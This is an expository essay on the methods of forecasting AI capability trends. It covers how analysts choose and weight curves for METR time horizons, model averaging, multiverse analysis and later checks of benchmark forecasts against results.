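In each of these examples, however, other people can check that the skill exists. The cyclist stays up, a biopsy confirms the diagnosis, and the shock follows the syllable. If an expert says a curve looks wrong for 2032, nobody can yet check whether the expert has the skill to judge that, and an expert without it would feel much the same as one who has it.

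### Could an algorithm combine the values?

Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, examined whether an analyst could write down the weights experts give to different values and replace the expert with a formula. He reads Kuhn as saying that many formulas are acceptable and nothing singles out one of them. He then shows that there may be no acceptable formula at all, which would be a worse problem.

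The argument is based on a 1951 theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow proved that no rule for combining voters' rankings of three or more options into one group ranking can meet four conditions at once. The rule must work for any set of rankings. If every voter prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's choice between two options must depend only on how voters rank those two. And no single voter's preferences may always decide the group's. Okasha applies the theorem with criteria in place of voters and theories in place of options.

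An invented example with three trend curves shows how the trouble starts.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | exponential | superexponential | sigmoid |
| Fit to past horizons | superexponential | sigmoid | exponential |
| Consistency with limits on money and chips | sigmoid | exponential | superexponential |

If the analyst compares the curves in pairs and goes with the majority of criteria, the exponential beats the superexponential curve by two criteria to one, the superexponential curve beats the sigmoid, and the sigmoid beats the exponential. Each curve loses to another, so majority rule does not settle the choice.

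An analyst can avoid this problem by measuring how well each model does on each criterion instead of only ranking the models. Information criteria do this by combining a measure of fit with a count of parameters. But there are several such formulas, and they can disagree. If an extra parameter raises the log-likelihood by 1.2 on 15 data points, AIC favours adding it and BIC does not. Okasha leaves open whether a further argument could show that one formula is right.

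A strong candidate for a rule is the Bayesian one, which multiplies each theory's prior probability by the probability the theory gives to the data. Analysts who use this rule can still start with different priors. Suppose the data favour superexponential growth over exponential growth by a factor of two. An analyst who initially gave superexponential growth a 45% probability, as Lifland did in April 2025, ends at 62%, while one who began at 10% ends at 18%. Their disagreement comes entirely from their initial judgements.

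Philosophers have also questioned whether Arrow's conditions suit theory choice. His theorem requires a rule that works for every possible set of rankings, but if simplicity means having few parameters, it will always rank a straight line above a parabola. Alexandru Marcoci and James Nguyen, in *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice*, argue that Arrow's theorem no longer threatens rational choice once one takes seriously the subjective part that Kuhn gave to each scientist. This defends the rationality of the individual scientist, but it does little to help a reader decide which of two rational forecasters to believe.

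### The choices an analyst makes before computing a score

Analysts of AI trends make judgements well before they compare curves, and the uncertainty they report leaves out much of the effect of these choices. The table lists six of them and how analysts handled each.

| Choice | What analysts did | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | METR fitted trends from 2019 and from 2023 | Doubling times of 207 and 131 days |
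| Which AI models count as frontier | Epoch AI kept record-setters in one data set and the main numbered releases in another | Which points determine the slope |
| Scale of the errors | A LessWrong contributor fitted one curve to logarithms and another to raw horizons | Whether a hyperbola beat an exponential |
| Candidate curves | Epoch AI left out the sigmoid, and Moss included one | Whether any forecast could level off |
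| Breakpoints | Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates and counted the best as one parameter | Whether BIC favoured a break |
| Priors | AI coding tools chose them for Moss | The date of a singularity |

The choice between two defensible start dates for a trend can move a forecast by years. Going from a 12-hour horizon to one of 125 working years takes 14.3 doublings, or 8.1 years at 207 days per doubling and 5.1 years at 131 days. Some of the difference comes from METR's new tasks. On the old ones, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, which gives 6.5 years.

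Defining frontier AI models as only those that set a new record can hide a stall in progress. If every later model were only as good as today's best, an analyst using this rule would add almost no new points, and the fitted line would stay about as steep as before. Epoch AI avoided this in one of its data sets by recording the best score for every day, so a stall would appear as a flat stretch. Keeping only record-setters also favours models whose measured scores happened to be too high.

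Even with only two options for each of the six choices, 64 analyses are possible, and most publications contain one or a few of them. Analysts usually make these choices after seeing the chart, so their expectations can influence the choices even when they are honest. For example, a person who expects acceleration will find a start in 2023 natural and will have good reasons for it.

### The dispute over intuitive estimates

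A sharp argument about such choices followed the publication of AI 2027. Lifland defended the forecast's intuitive numbers in several exchanges with critics. He argued that it is important to forecast when very advanced AI will arrive, and that a forecast covering all the main factors needs intuitive estimates for several of them. He said forecasters should still publish the result, because an explicit calculation exposes their reasoning better than a date with a vague justification. He added that intelligence analysts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, routinely use intuitive estimates.

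One critic answered that readers could not reproduce the numbers, and so could not tell why a forecaster had picked them. The critic did not object to publication, but complained that the most influential assumptions were in appendices and that the forecasters had not published tests of how much each assumption changed the answer. After editing the code, the critic concluded that the headline date depended almost entirely on two assumptions, the shrinking doubling times and the speed-up from AI-assisted research. Forecasts of compute and estimates of what AI could already do hardly affected it.

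Lifland agreed that more tests would have been better, but thought that they would have taken much longer and would not have changed his broad conclusion that a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was a serious possibility. The later corrections moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder by more than two years, which suggests that the first version needed more testing. They still left a 30% chance of one by the end of 2027, which is consistent with Lifland's conclusion.

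Another critic thought that when a forecaster extends a trend other people measured, the data provide some support independent of the forecaster. But the critic thought a forecaster who also picks the function and sets its most sensitive parameters by intuition might as well draw the curve by hand. The critic gave the calculation almost no weight, but gave some to the forecasters' intuitions because they knew the field and had forecast well before.

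Lifland mostly accepted the distinction and said that the number of free parameters was a reason for distrust. But he said the calculation was more than decoration because it had changed people's minds. His own expected date had moved earlier and then later, and Kokotajlo's had moved to 2028 largely because of the model. He conceded that the write-up did not make prominent how much depended on judgement. He had not considered a prominent warning before publication, and in his reply to the critic he hesitated to add one because some readers might then dismiss the forecast entirely. He admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. The write-up did show that different people's judgement-based estimates, put into the same model, gave medians of 2027, 2028 and 2032.

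A third objection was that a single number can suggest knowledge the forecaster does not have. The critic argued that a forecaster who can find no reason to prefer a median of 40 to one of 50 should report the whole range from 40 to 50. Intuition may still be good enough for coarse distinctions, such as preferring 2030 to 2060 as a date for very advanced AI. Lifland replied that he did not expect to determine the parameters precisely, and that the work was valuable because it gave people a framework to think with.

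Publishing the code let readers check part of the forecast, and titotal found the faulty formula for the research speed-up that way. Nobody could have found it if the forecast had only stated that AI would automate coding in 2027. Readers can also change the numbers chosen by intuition and see how the forecast changes, but rerunning the model cannot show whether the original numbers were right. The critics are therefore correct that an explicit model does not turn an intuition into a measurement, though it does narrow an argument about dates to an argument about a few numbers.

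### Experiments on choosing forecasting models

Psychologists and operations researchers have tested how well people choose forecasting models, mostly on business and economic data. In *Judgmental selection of forecasting models*, Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues (2018) compared the choices of almost 700 participants, some of whom forecast for a living, with those of a standard algorithm that uses information criteria. Some participants picked a model from a set. Others only judged whether a series had a trend and whether it was seasonal, and their answers determined the model.

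In a study by Petropoulos and colleagues, people chose models as well as the algorithm did, or better. They were also better at avoiding the worst models, which can matter more than finding the best one. Suppose three models have typical errors of 1, 2 and 10. An algorithm that picks the best model 80% of the time and the worst 20% of the time has an average error of 2.8. A person who always picks the second-best model has an average error of 2. In the study, combining the algorithm's choice with a person's, or combining the choices of several people, gave even better results.

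Shari De Baets and Nigel Harvey reported two experiments in 2020. In one, 191 people looked at how several models had performed on a time series and chose the one they thought best. Their choices gave more accurate forecasts than an average of all the models. They chose better when the models differed more in quality and when the series was less noisy. In the other experiment, 161 people made a forecast, saw a model's forecast, and could then change their own. Better models influenced them more, and with practice they became more willing to follow the good ones.

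People who look at a forecast on a chart tend to ask whether it resembles the earlier data in the series. In 2023 Fotios Petropoulos and Enno Siemsen built an algorithm that measures this resemblance and uses it, along with past accuracy, to choose a forecast. On large collections of real series, it selected better forecasts than the usual criteria did.

These results are encouraging for judgement, but choosing a curve for AI differs from the experimental task in ways that mostly put the analyst at a disadvantage. The experimenters used series whose later values they already knew, and the forecasts extended only a short way beyond the data. De Baets and Harvey's participants did worst when the models were similar and the data noisy, which is the situation of an analyst comparing four curves for time horizons. Resemblance to past data is also a poor way to judge whether a trend will bend,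 because the continuation that looks most like a straight trend on a logarithmic chart is a straight line.

Harvey and Stian Reimers found in 2013 that people also tend to flatten long-term trends when they extend them by eye, which would make an analyst lean towards a sigmoid. Other researchers have found that people see patterns in noise, and that would make them lean towards a breakpoint.

Averaging several experts' judgements reduces only the errors they do not share. If ten forecasters make independent errors, the error of their average is typically about a third of one person's. If any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error of the average is still about three-quarters of one person's. People who forecast AI read the same charts and posts, and often talk to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

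### How far qualified analysts differ on the same data

Researchers have measured how much an analyst's judgement affects a result by giving many teams the same data set and question. Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published the best-known study, *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, in 2018. They gave 29 teams, with 61 analysts in all, records of more than 2,000 football players and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin.

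The teams reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for the darkest-skinned players as for the lightest. The median was 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, and nine did not. Between them, the teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. They had commented on each other's methods before finishing, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the spread. The analysts' expertise, their earlier beliefs about the answer, and the ratings other teams gave their methods did not explain the spread either.

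Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues ran a larger study in 2020 with brain scans from 108 people who were deciding whether to accept gambles. Seventy teams tested the same nine hypotheses about which brain regions would respond, and no two teams processed the data the same way. For one hypothesis, 84% of teams reported a significant result, and for three others only about 6% did. For the remaining five, 21% to 37% did, so a reader's conclusion would have depended on which team's paper they read.

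Most of the teams' intermediate maps of brain activity were nevertheless similar. The teams differed mainly in the later steps that turned a map into a yes-or-no answer. Similarly, Moss's four curves looked alike over the past data and differed only in their forecasts.

Neither study shows which teams were right, because nobody knew the true answer. Both show that qualified analysts can reach widely different results, and that choosing a more expert analyst may not narrow the range. The teams were describing data they already had. Analysts who extrapolate a curve have the same freedom in preparing their data, and they must also choose a functional form, which the data barely constrain.

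### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein studied how firefighters and nurses make good decisions under pressure. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they looked for where they disagreed and found that they agreed on most points. They concluded that people can trust an expert's intuition when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players and experienced fire commanders meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not. Kahneman and Klein also warned that a person's confidence is a poor guide, because people feel sure of intuitions they never had the chance to train.

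Long-range AI forecasters get little feedback. A forecaster who made a five-year forecast at the end of every year since 2019 would so far have seen two results, for periods that overlap by four years. Someone who forecasts the next day's weather each day sees about 1,800 results in five years. Most current AI forecasters started after 2019 and have seen none of their five-year forecasts resolved.

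Horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, so the environment has some regularity. But an expert who chooses between an exponential and a sigmoid is forecasting when the exponential growth will end, and has no repeated cases to learn from. Trends in other technologies have levelled off, but for different reasons and after very different lengths of time, so it is hard to say which cues an expert could have learned from them.

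Forecasts of the next few months come closer to meeting the conditions. Leading companies release AI models several times a year, benchmark results follow within days or weeks, and forecasters can compare each result with what they expected. But the feedback on time horizons has worsened because METR's plot ended in May 2026.

Kahneman and Klein pointed out that a person can be skilled at some parts of a job and not others without noticing the boundary. An engineer may be very good at predicting whether next month's AI model will pass a coding test. That record is not evidence that the engineer can predict whether the trend will bend in 2029, although it will make their opinion sound more authoritative.

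Expert judgement has been useful where other people could soon check it against the tasks, data or code. METR's staff found the faulty tasks in their own suite, Kwa noticed that Moss had left out years of measurements, and a LessWrong contributor spotted the mismatched scales behind the hyperbolic fit. None of them needed a settled theory of AI progress to find these errors.

Experts can also reject impossible curves, such as a straight line that takes a benchmark score past 100%. They should be slower to reject a curve only because it looks strange. Duhem recalled that for thousands of years hardly any principle seemed more certain than that light travels in straight lines. Carpenters and surveyors defined a straight line by it. Physicists gave up the principle when they stopped explaining away diffraction as an error. An expert looking at a smooth trend in 2023 might have found a sudden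 near-doubling in the pace of AI progress just as unreasonable, but Epoch AI's best estimate is that one happened in April 2024.

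## Reporting all the good fits instead of choosing one

An expert who has never seen how a five-year AI forecast turned out has little basis for choosing one curve to forecast 2032. Some statisticians think analysts in this position should report all the curves that fit well. If four curves fit equally well, the data support all four forecasts, and an analyst who publishes only one hides the others from people who might have acted on them.

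Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, argue this for prediction models in general. They studied how heavily COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, depends on race and sex. Because the company keeps its formula secret, they took a broad class of models that could predict COMPAS scores fairly accurately, and computed the most and the least that any of them depended on race, sex and possible proxies. They concluded that these variables were probably not the dominant factors. They did not have to decide which model was right, but they assumed that some well-fitting model in the class depended on the variables as much as COMPAS does.

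For AI trends, the equivalent is the prediction envelope, which Mlodozeniec and Frei can certify for simple scaling laws. But many readers want a single probability, and an analyst has to average the curves to provide one.

### Why an average often beats one pick

In 1906 Francis Galton, an English scientist, collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight from a competition and found that the middle guess was within nine pounds of the truth. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the modern research to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, who worked out how to weight a pair of forecasts. For squared errors, the gain from a simple average has an exact size:

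(error of the average)² = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

Suppose three curves put a milestone in 2029, 2030 and 2034, and it arrives in 2032. The squared errors are 9, 4 and 4, which average 5.7. The mean forecast is 2031, with a squared error of 1. The difference of 4.7 is the variance of the three dates. An analyst who picks a curve at random will therefore do no better on average than the mean forecast, but one who can recognize the best curve may. If the milestone arrives in 2036, all three dates are too early, so the mean misses by five years and the 2034 curve by only two.

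Wang and colleagues point out that forecasts often miss in the same direction, and AI trend curves are an extreme case. Analysts fit them all to the same dozen or so points, so one measurement that overstates a strong AI model's ability can raise every curve.

Averages have still done well in forecasting competitions. Wang and colleagues report that in the first M-competition, which covered 1,001 time series, a simple average beat the individual methods that went into it. In the later M4 competition, an equally weighted average came third on yearly series, and the median of four simple methods came sixth for point forecasts overall. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 86% of the winning bots in a Fall 2025 forecasting tournament combined several forecasts. That would be good evidence for averaging if the losing bots combined forecasts less often.

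Averaging dates fails when a curve never reaches the milestone, as with Moss's saturating curve. The analyst can avoid this by averaging the curves' probabilities that the milestone arrives by a given date. The resulting distribution may have two peaks, one from curves that predict 2029 and another from curves that predict 2033 or later. The analyst should then show both, because the mean may fall on a date that few of the curves predict.

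### Weights from priors

Bayesian model averaging starts with a prior probability for each model and multiplies it by the model's marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the model gave to the data before anyone fitted its parameters. The weight of model k is

w_k = p(y | M_k) p(M_k) / Σ p(y | M_j) p(M_j)

where y is the data, p(M_k) is the prior, and the sum runs over all the models on the list. If one of them is true and the priors are right, this is the best possible average.

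The marginal likelihood depends strongly on the prior for each parameter. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a parameter whose estimate lies between −1 and 1, with a normal prior centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Increasing the standard deviation to 100 hardly changes the estimate, because both priors are nearly flat in that range, but it divides the model's posterior probability by about 10. Suppose that parameter is the bend in a quadratic trend, and the quadratic and a straight line each have half the weight under the original prior. The quadratic's weight falls to 9% with a standard deviation of 100 and to 1% with a standard deviation of 1,000. Moss's untested priors affect the fitted curves much less than they would affect weights like these.

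A popular shortcut avoids these priors by weighting models with information criteria. Each model's weight is proportional to e^(−Δ/2), where Δ is the gap between its AIC and the lowest AIC. In Epoch AI's comparison of one line with two joined lines, the two joined lines get 93% of the weight under AIC and 85% under BIC.

Analysts can also weight each model in proportion to e raised to its leave-one-out score. Moss treated a six-point spread in these scores as a tie, but this method would give the best curve about 400 times (e⁶) the weight of the worst. Yao and colleagues show that such weights should allow for the uncertainty in the scores, and propose a version that does.

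### Weights from held-out results

Yao and colleagues recommend a method called stacking, which looks for the mixture of models that best predicts held-out results. From each model's leave-one-out probabilities, the analyst chooses the weights that maximize

Σ ln( Σ w_k p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, M_k) )

The outer sum runs over the data points and the inner one over the models. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one.

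A small example shows how Bayesian averaging and stacking differ. Model A gives a probability of 0.4 to each of 60 results and 0.1 to each of another 40. Model B gives 0.1 to each of the 60 and 0.4 to each of the 40, and neither model has any parameters to fit. With equal priors, Bayesian averaging favours A by 4²⁰, or about a trillion to one, because it estimates the chance that A is true on the assumption that either A or B is. Stacking gives A two-thirds of the weight. The resulting mixture gives 0.3 to each of the 60 results and 0.2 to each of the other 40, and its log score is about 10 points better than A's. If neither model is true, the mixture is more useful than A alone.

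Korenblit gave a broken line 64% of the weight on METR's data, using a method that, like stacking, weights models by how well they predict. But leave-one-out tests mostly measure prediction between existing data points, where curves that fit equally well nearly agree. Changing the weights therefore barely changes the score, so noise can determine how much weight each curve gets in a forecast for 2032.

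### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Combining forecasts with equal weights often works at least as well as weighting them by past accuracy, although accuracy-based weights ought to do better. Stock and Watson compared many weighting schemes in 2004 and named this the forecast combination puzzle. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), they found that the best schemes often adapted little or not at all to the data.

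Smith and Wallis explained much of it in 2009 by the error in estimating the weights. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have independent errors, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.2 years. The best weight for the more accurate one is

1.2² / (1.0² + 1.2²) = 59%

and the combined forecast then has a typical error of 0.77 years. Equal weights give 0.78. The analyst can gain less than 2% even by knowing the right weight exactly, and has to estimate it from past errors. With n past forecasts, the estimate is typically off by about 0.48/√n. It does worse than equal weights, on average, until n is about 29. An analyst with 15 AI models gets about seven overlapping tests.

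*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) argues that estimation error does not fully explain the puzzle. According to *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023), two sets of weights have to be surprisingly different before the resulting forecasts differ meaningfully in accuracy, because noise in fitting the models can be much larger than the effect of the weights.

This is a good reason not to fine-tune the curves' weights on a short record. But equal weights are not a neutral choice when forecasting AI in 2030, because the curves are so far apart by then that changing the weights can turn an unlikely event into a likely one.

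### How the judgement moves into the weights

Suppose an exponential, a superexponential curve and a sigmoid fit equally well, and imply probabilities of 10%, 70% and 0% that a milestone is reached by 2030. With equal weights, the combined probability is (10 + 70 + 0)/3, or about 27%. An analyst who is persuaded by the argument that successive doublings get easier might choose weights of 20%, 70% and 10%, which raise it to 2 + 49 + 0, or 51%. The data are the same in both cases, so the forecast still depends on the analyst's judgement, now through the choice of weights instead of the choice of curve.

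Hilton disputed whether a superexponential fit to METR's time horizons deserves more than 5% of the weight. The AI 2027 forecasters replied that they had at first given superexponential and exponential growth equal weight. In the example, if the exponential curve gets the remaining weight, the combined forecast is 13% when the superexponential curve gets 5% of the weight and 40% when it gets half.

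In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss also considered someone who believes growth is superexponential and gives the quadratic and the power law equal weight. Under Moss's marginal definition of 80% success, the mean date for reaching a 125-year horizon is December 2030 for the quadratic and September 2031 for the power law, so the combined mean is in the spring of 2031. Including the linear curve with equal weight moves the combined mean to mid-2032.

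Publishing the weight given to each fit lets a reader who disagrees substitute other weights and recalculate quickly, which is impossible if the analyst publishes only the chosen curve.

### Running every defensible analysis

Averaging deals with the choice of curve but not with choices the analyst makes before fitting it, such as the start date. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to show how much such choices matter. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher lists the reasonable options at each step, runs every combination and reports all the results.

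Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) developed a similar method in *Specification Curve* and tried it on a published finding that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. They identified five decisions, including which storms to leave out and how to measure femininity, and found 1,728 reasonable combinations. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Most had the sign the original researchers predicted, but only 37 supported the finding with statistical significance. If names had no effect, a valid 5% test would still be significant in about 86 of the 1,728 analyses on average. To test all the analyses together, they shuffled the names among the hurricanes many times and reran every analysis each time, which showed what results to expect when names have no effect.

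Trend analysts have reason to be careful about the length of the period they study. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025), a multiverse analysis, reports that this choice mattered most and that changing it led to a different outcome in 86.3% of analyses. Even the number of digits kept in rounding could change a result.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, 2026) comes close to a small multiverse analysis of Claude Opus 4.6. It combines several success curves with two sets of tasks and corrects each result for errors in the task lengths.

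| Success curve | 50% horizon, all tasks | 50% horizon, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Logistic, same slope for all AI models | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

Leaving out the public tasks lowers the figure in every row by 23 to 30%, which is more than the gap between any two curves in the same column. The lowest figure is less than half of METR's headline estimate of 12 hours. At a 131-day doubling time, that difference equals about five months of growth.

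Not every possible analysis belongs in the reported set. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, ask when options are truly arbitrary and when one is better justified than another. As a robustness check, Kwa and colleagues calculated time horizons from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for which contractors had estimated the time needed. The horizon of o1 was about 60 times that of Claude 3 Opus on SWE-bench Verified, compared with six times on METR's tasks. But when METR timed people on four of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The contractors' estimates were too short for easy problems, which shrank the horizons of weak AI models and steepened the trend. Including this analysis on equal terms would widen the range because of inaccurate time estimates.

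Some ranges also combine estimates of different quantities. *Think Fast* (2026) measured the time horizons of AI models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and found doubling times from 246 to 387 days across task categories. Over three years, time horizons would grow 22-fold at the fastest rate and 7-fold at the slowest. They may be growing at different rates in different categories, although several categories contain few benchmarks and the estimates are noisy.

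The share of analyses that agree depends on how many options the researcher listed for each step, so it should not be read as a probability. *IPMAN* (2026), a paper on how to display multiverse results, reports that scholars tend to reject readings that focus on the spread of estimates and prefer to use a multiverse to study the analytic choices, which the usual charts make hard. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) cites work suggesting that a few models with good theoretical grounds are often more informative than a massive multiverse.

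Analysts also don't need to report every good fit where good tests exist. Nguyen and Fithian could reasonably keep only the success curve with the best held-out scores, because they were estimating success at task lengths the data covered.

### When the true curve is not on the list

A weighted average of point forecasts always lies between the lowest and the highest of them, so no weights can make the average correct when all the forecasts are too low or all are too high. METR's original exponential and the Wharton sigmoid were both far too low for Opus 4.6, so any average of the two was too low as well.

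Yao and colleagues explain that when the true process is not among the candidate models, Bayesian averaging eventually puts all the weight on the single closest one as data accumulate, so the analyst ends up nearly certain of a wrong curve. Stacking avoids that, but a mixture cannot reproduce every kind of process, a limit that Yao and colleagues concede and Yoo (2018) repeats in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*. For example, if AI progress is the sum of two trends, a forecast that gives each an even chance of being the only trend has the wrong shape.

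Yao and colleagues would ideally replace the list with one larger model that contains the candidates as special cases. Moss's power law contains the linear curve in this way, but no such model can include a mechanism that nobody has thought of. A cruder remedy is to reserve some weight for an unlisted curve. If the analyst in the earlier example gives 10% to "none of these" and 30% to each listed curve, the listed curves contribute 24%. The unlisted curve could add 0 to 10 percentage points, so the analyst reports 24% to 34% instead of 27%.

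The analyst also chooses which curves to list, and with equal weights that choice can change the average substantially. Adding a second superexponential curve that gives the milestone a 65% probability raises the average from 27% to 36%. Adding a second sigmoid instead lowers it to 20%. The average changes in both cases even though the analyst has no new evidence about AI. Simonsohn and colleagues leave out redundant analyses for this reason. For curves, the analyst can first divide the weight equally among types, then among the curves of each type. With two superexponential curves, that gives 26%, close to the original 27%.

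Competent people will still draw up different lists of valid analyses. Simonsohn and colleagues accept this. They claim only that if two researchers each publish their full set, a reader can tell whether they disagree about which analyses are valid or just showed different selections from similar sets.

### What a wide range is good for

The most practical objection is that a range from 0% to 70% is useless to someone who has to decide, but that depends on the options. Suppose an agency would lose $100 million if the milestone arrived by 2030 and it was unprepared. It could wait, prepare fully now for $30 million, or spend $4 million on plans and monitoring, which would let it prepare late for $40 million if the milestone came. The table gives each option's expected cost in millions of dollars under each curve.

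| Option | Sigmoid (0%) | Exponential (10%) | Superexponential (70%) | Largest excess over the cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 70 | 40 |
| Prepare fully now | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Plan and monitor | 4 | 8 | 32 | 4 |

Planning and monitoring would cost at most $4 million more than the best choice, whichever curve is right, so the agency can choose it without deciding how much weight to give each curve. This is the strongest argument for reporting a range.

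Without that option, the range does not determine what the agency should do. Full preparation is cheaper than waiting only if the probability is above 30%, so waiting is cheaper under equal weights (27%) and preparing is cheaper under the other analyst's weights (51%). The agency then has to judge how plausible each curve is, or decide how much it minds being wrong in each direction. Even so, it learns that its decision depends on whether the probability is above 30%, and it can ignore disagreements that do not cross that threshold.

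A range also helps show which data are worth collecting. In the table for Opus 4.6, the choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of success curve, so METR would learn more about that horizon from new tasks than from another formula. Determining the shape of the trend would take different data. Moss's linear curve reaches a one-month horizon, about 167 working hours, 10 months after the quadratic one. When the quadratic curve gets there, the linear curve is 2.3 doublings behind, at about 33 hours. That fivefold gap is wider than METR's usual interval of a factor of two in each direction, so a few good measurements would probably separate the curves. METR would need to build tasks that take people between one and four working weeks, and time people on them, before AI models reach those horizons. Timing more people on the existing tasks would be cheaper, but it would mostly move both curves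 up or down together.

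## How earlier choices of curve turned out

Many forecasts from late 2024 and 2025 can now be compared with what happened. A forecast can miss for reasons unrelated to the curve. The inputs may be wrong because the forecaster started from an out-of-date score or fitted the wrong period. There may also be a problem with the test: it may have changed, scores may have neared the maximum, or it may have measured something other than the ability people cared about.

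### Benchmark scores one year ahead

In January 2024 David Owen of Epoch AI published an early test, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, which fitted benchmark scores against training compute and extrapolated to AI models trained with ten times as much. The average error was 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks. The overall score had a smaller error because errors on separate tasks partly cancel. The test left out most errors in the inputs, since Owen already knew how much compute each AI model had used, while someone who forecasts by date has to estimate that too.

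A survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, is closer to ordinary forecasting. In it, 421 people predicted what the best scores would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, or 72% with o3 | 88% | 81% |
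| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 41% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, but the Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Based on the forecasters' stated reasons, Epoch AI thought some had not extrapolated the Cybench trend at all. Others had expected developers to avoid publishing high scores that might look dangerous, so their mistake was about which scores would be reported.

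The SWE-bench forecast was too high, partly because some people expected scores to climb the steep part of an S-curve to about 90%, near where they thought the benchmark would saturate. That ceiling was reasonable, since AI models had collectively solved 87% of the problems, but no single model had come that close to it by the end of the year.

The highest attainable score on RE-Bench, averaged over its seven tasks, is about 1.82. A few people forecast higher scores, which are impossible, and the logistic curve that the AI 2027 forecasters fitted also had too high a ceiling, at 2.0.

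People who expected AI to surpass human workers at every task by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate, so one year of benchmark scores gave little indication of which had the better long-run view.

The survey's largest miss was on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as high. The survey had given a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024, but the figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI thinks many forecasters multiplied the number they were given. If so, the median forecaster expected 3.4-fold growth, and actual growth was about 4.8-fold. The 1.9-fold miss is then a 1.36-fold error in the starting figure times a 1.4-fold error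 in the growth rate, so nearly half of it came from an input that was four months out of date.

### FrontierMath from 32% to 94%

A year later, a forecast for the same mathematics benchmark was much further off. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. Todd, who joined the LEAP forecasting panel in August 2025, forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. He also forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but the score was already 53% at the end of 2025. Both of his forecasts were higher than most of the panel's.

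Todd gives two reasons. In early 2025 he could not tell whether progress would continue on the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the older one, so he often forecast something halfway between them. He also judged gains at low scores on the wrong scale. He treated a rise from 2% to 4% more like one from 10% to 12%, but on a logarithmic scale it is as large as one from 10% to 20%.

The three curves from the earlier benchmark example show how much a forecast depends on the scale and the starting score. In each row of the table, the curves are fitted to a score for the end of 2024 and the 40.7% score for the end of 2025, then extended to the end of September 2026.

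| Score used for the end of 2024 | Straight line | Gompertz | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 70% | 74% | 91% |
| 24%, with o3 | 53% | 53% | 55% |

With the lower starting score, the logistic came within three points of the 94% that AI models had reached, and the straight line was 24 points too low. With the higher score, all three curves were about 40 points too low, so the choice between them hardly mattered. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so an analyst could defend either starting score. This is one hindsight calculation on one benchmark, so it is weak evidence for the logistic, but it shows that a seemingly minor decision about which AI models to count can matter more than the functional form.

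### METR's 2025 trend against later horizons

In early 2025, analysts extrapolating time horizons mainly chose between two exponential trends, METR's long-run trend, which doubled every 207 days, and the one the AI 2027 forecasters cited, which doubled every 3.5 months. The table extends both from OpenAI's o1, which was released in December 2024 and had a horizon of 40 minutes according to Lee. It also shows a forecast halfway between them on the logarithmic scale, the approach Todd took.

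| AI model and release date | 207-day doubling | 3.5-month doubling | Halfway | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.5 hours | 3.3 hours | 2.2 hours | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.8 hours | 10.7 hours | 5.5 hours | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3.4 hours | 16 hours | 7.4 hours | about 16 hours |

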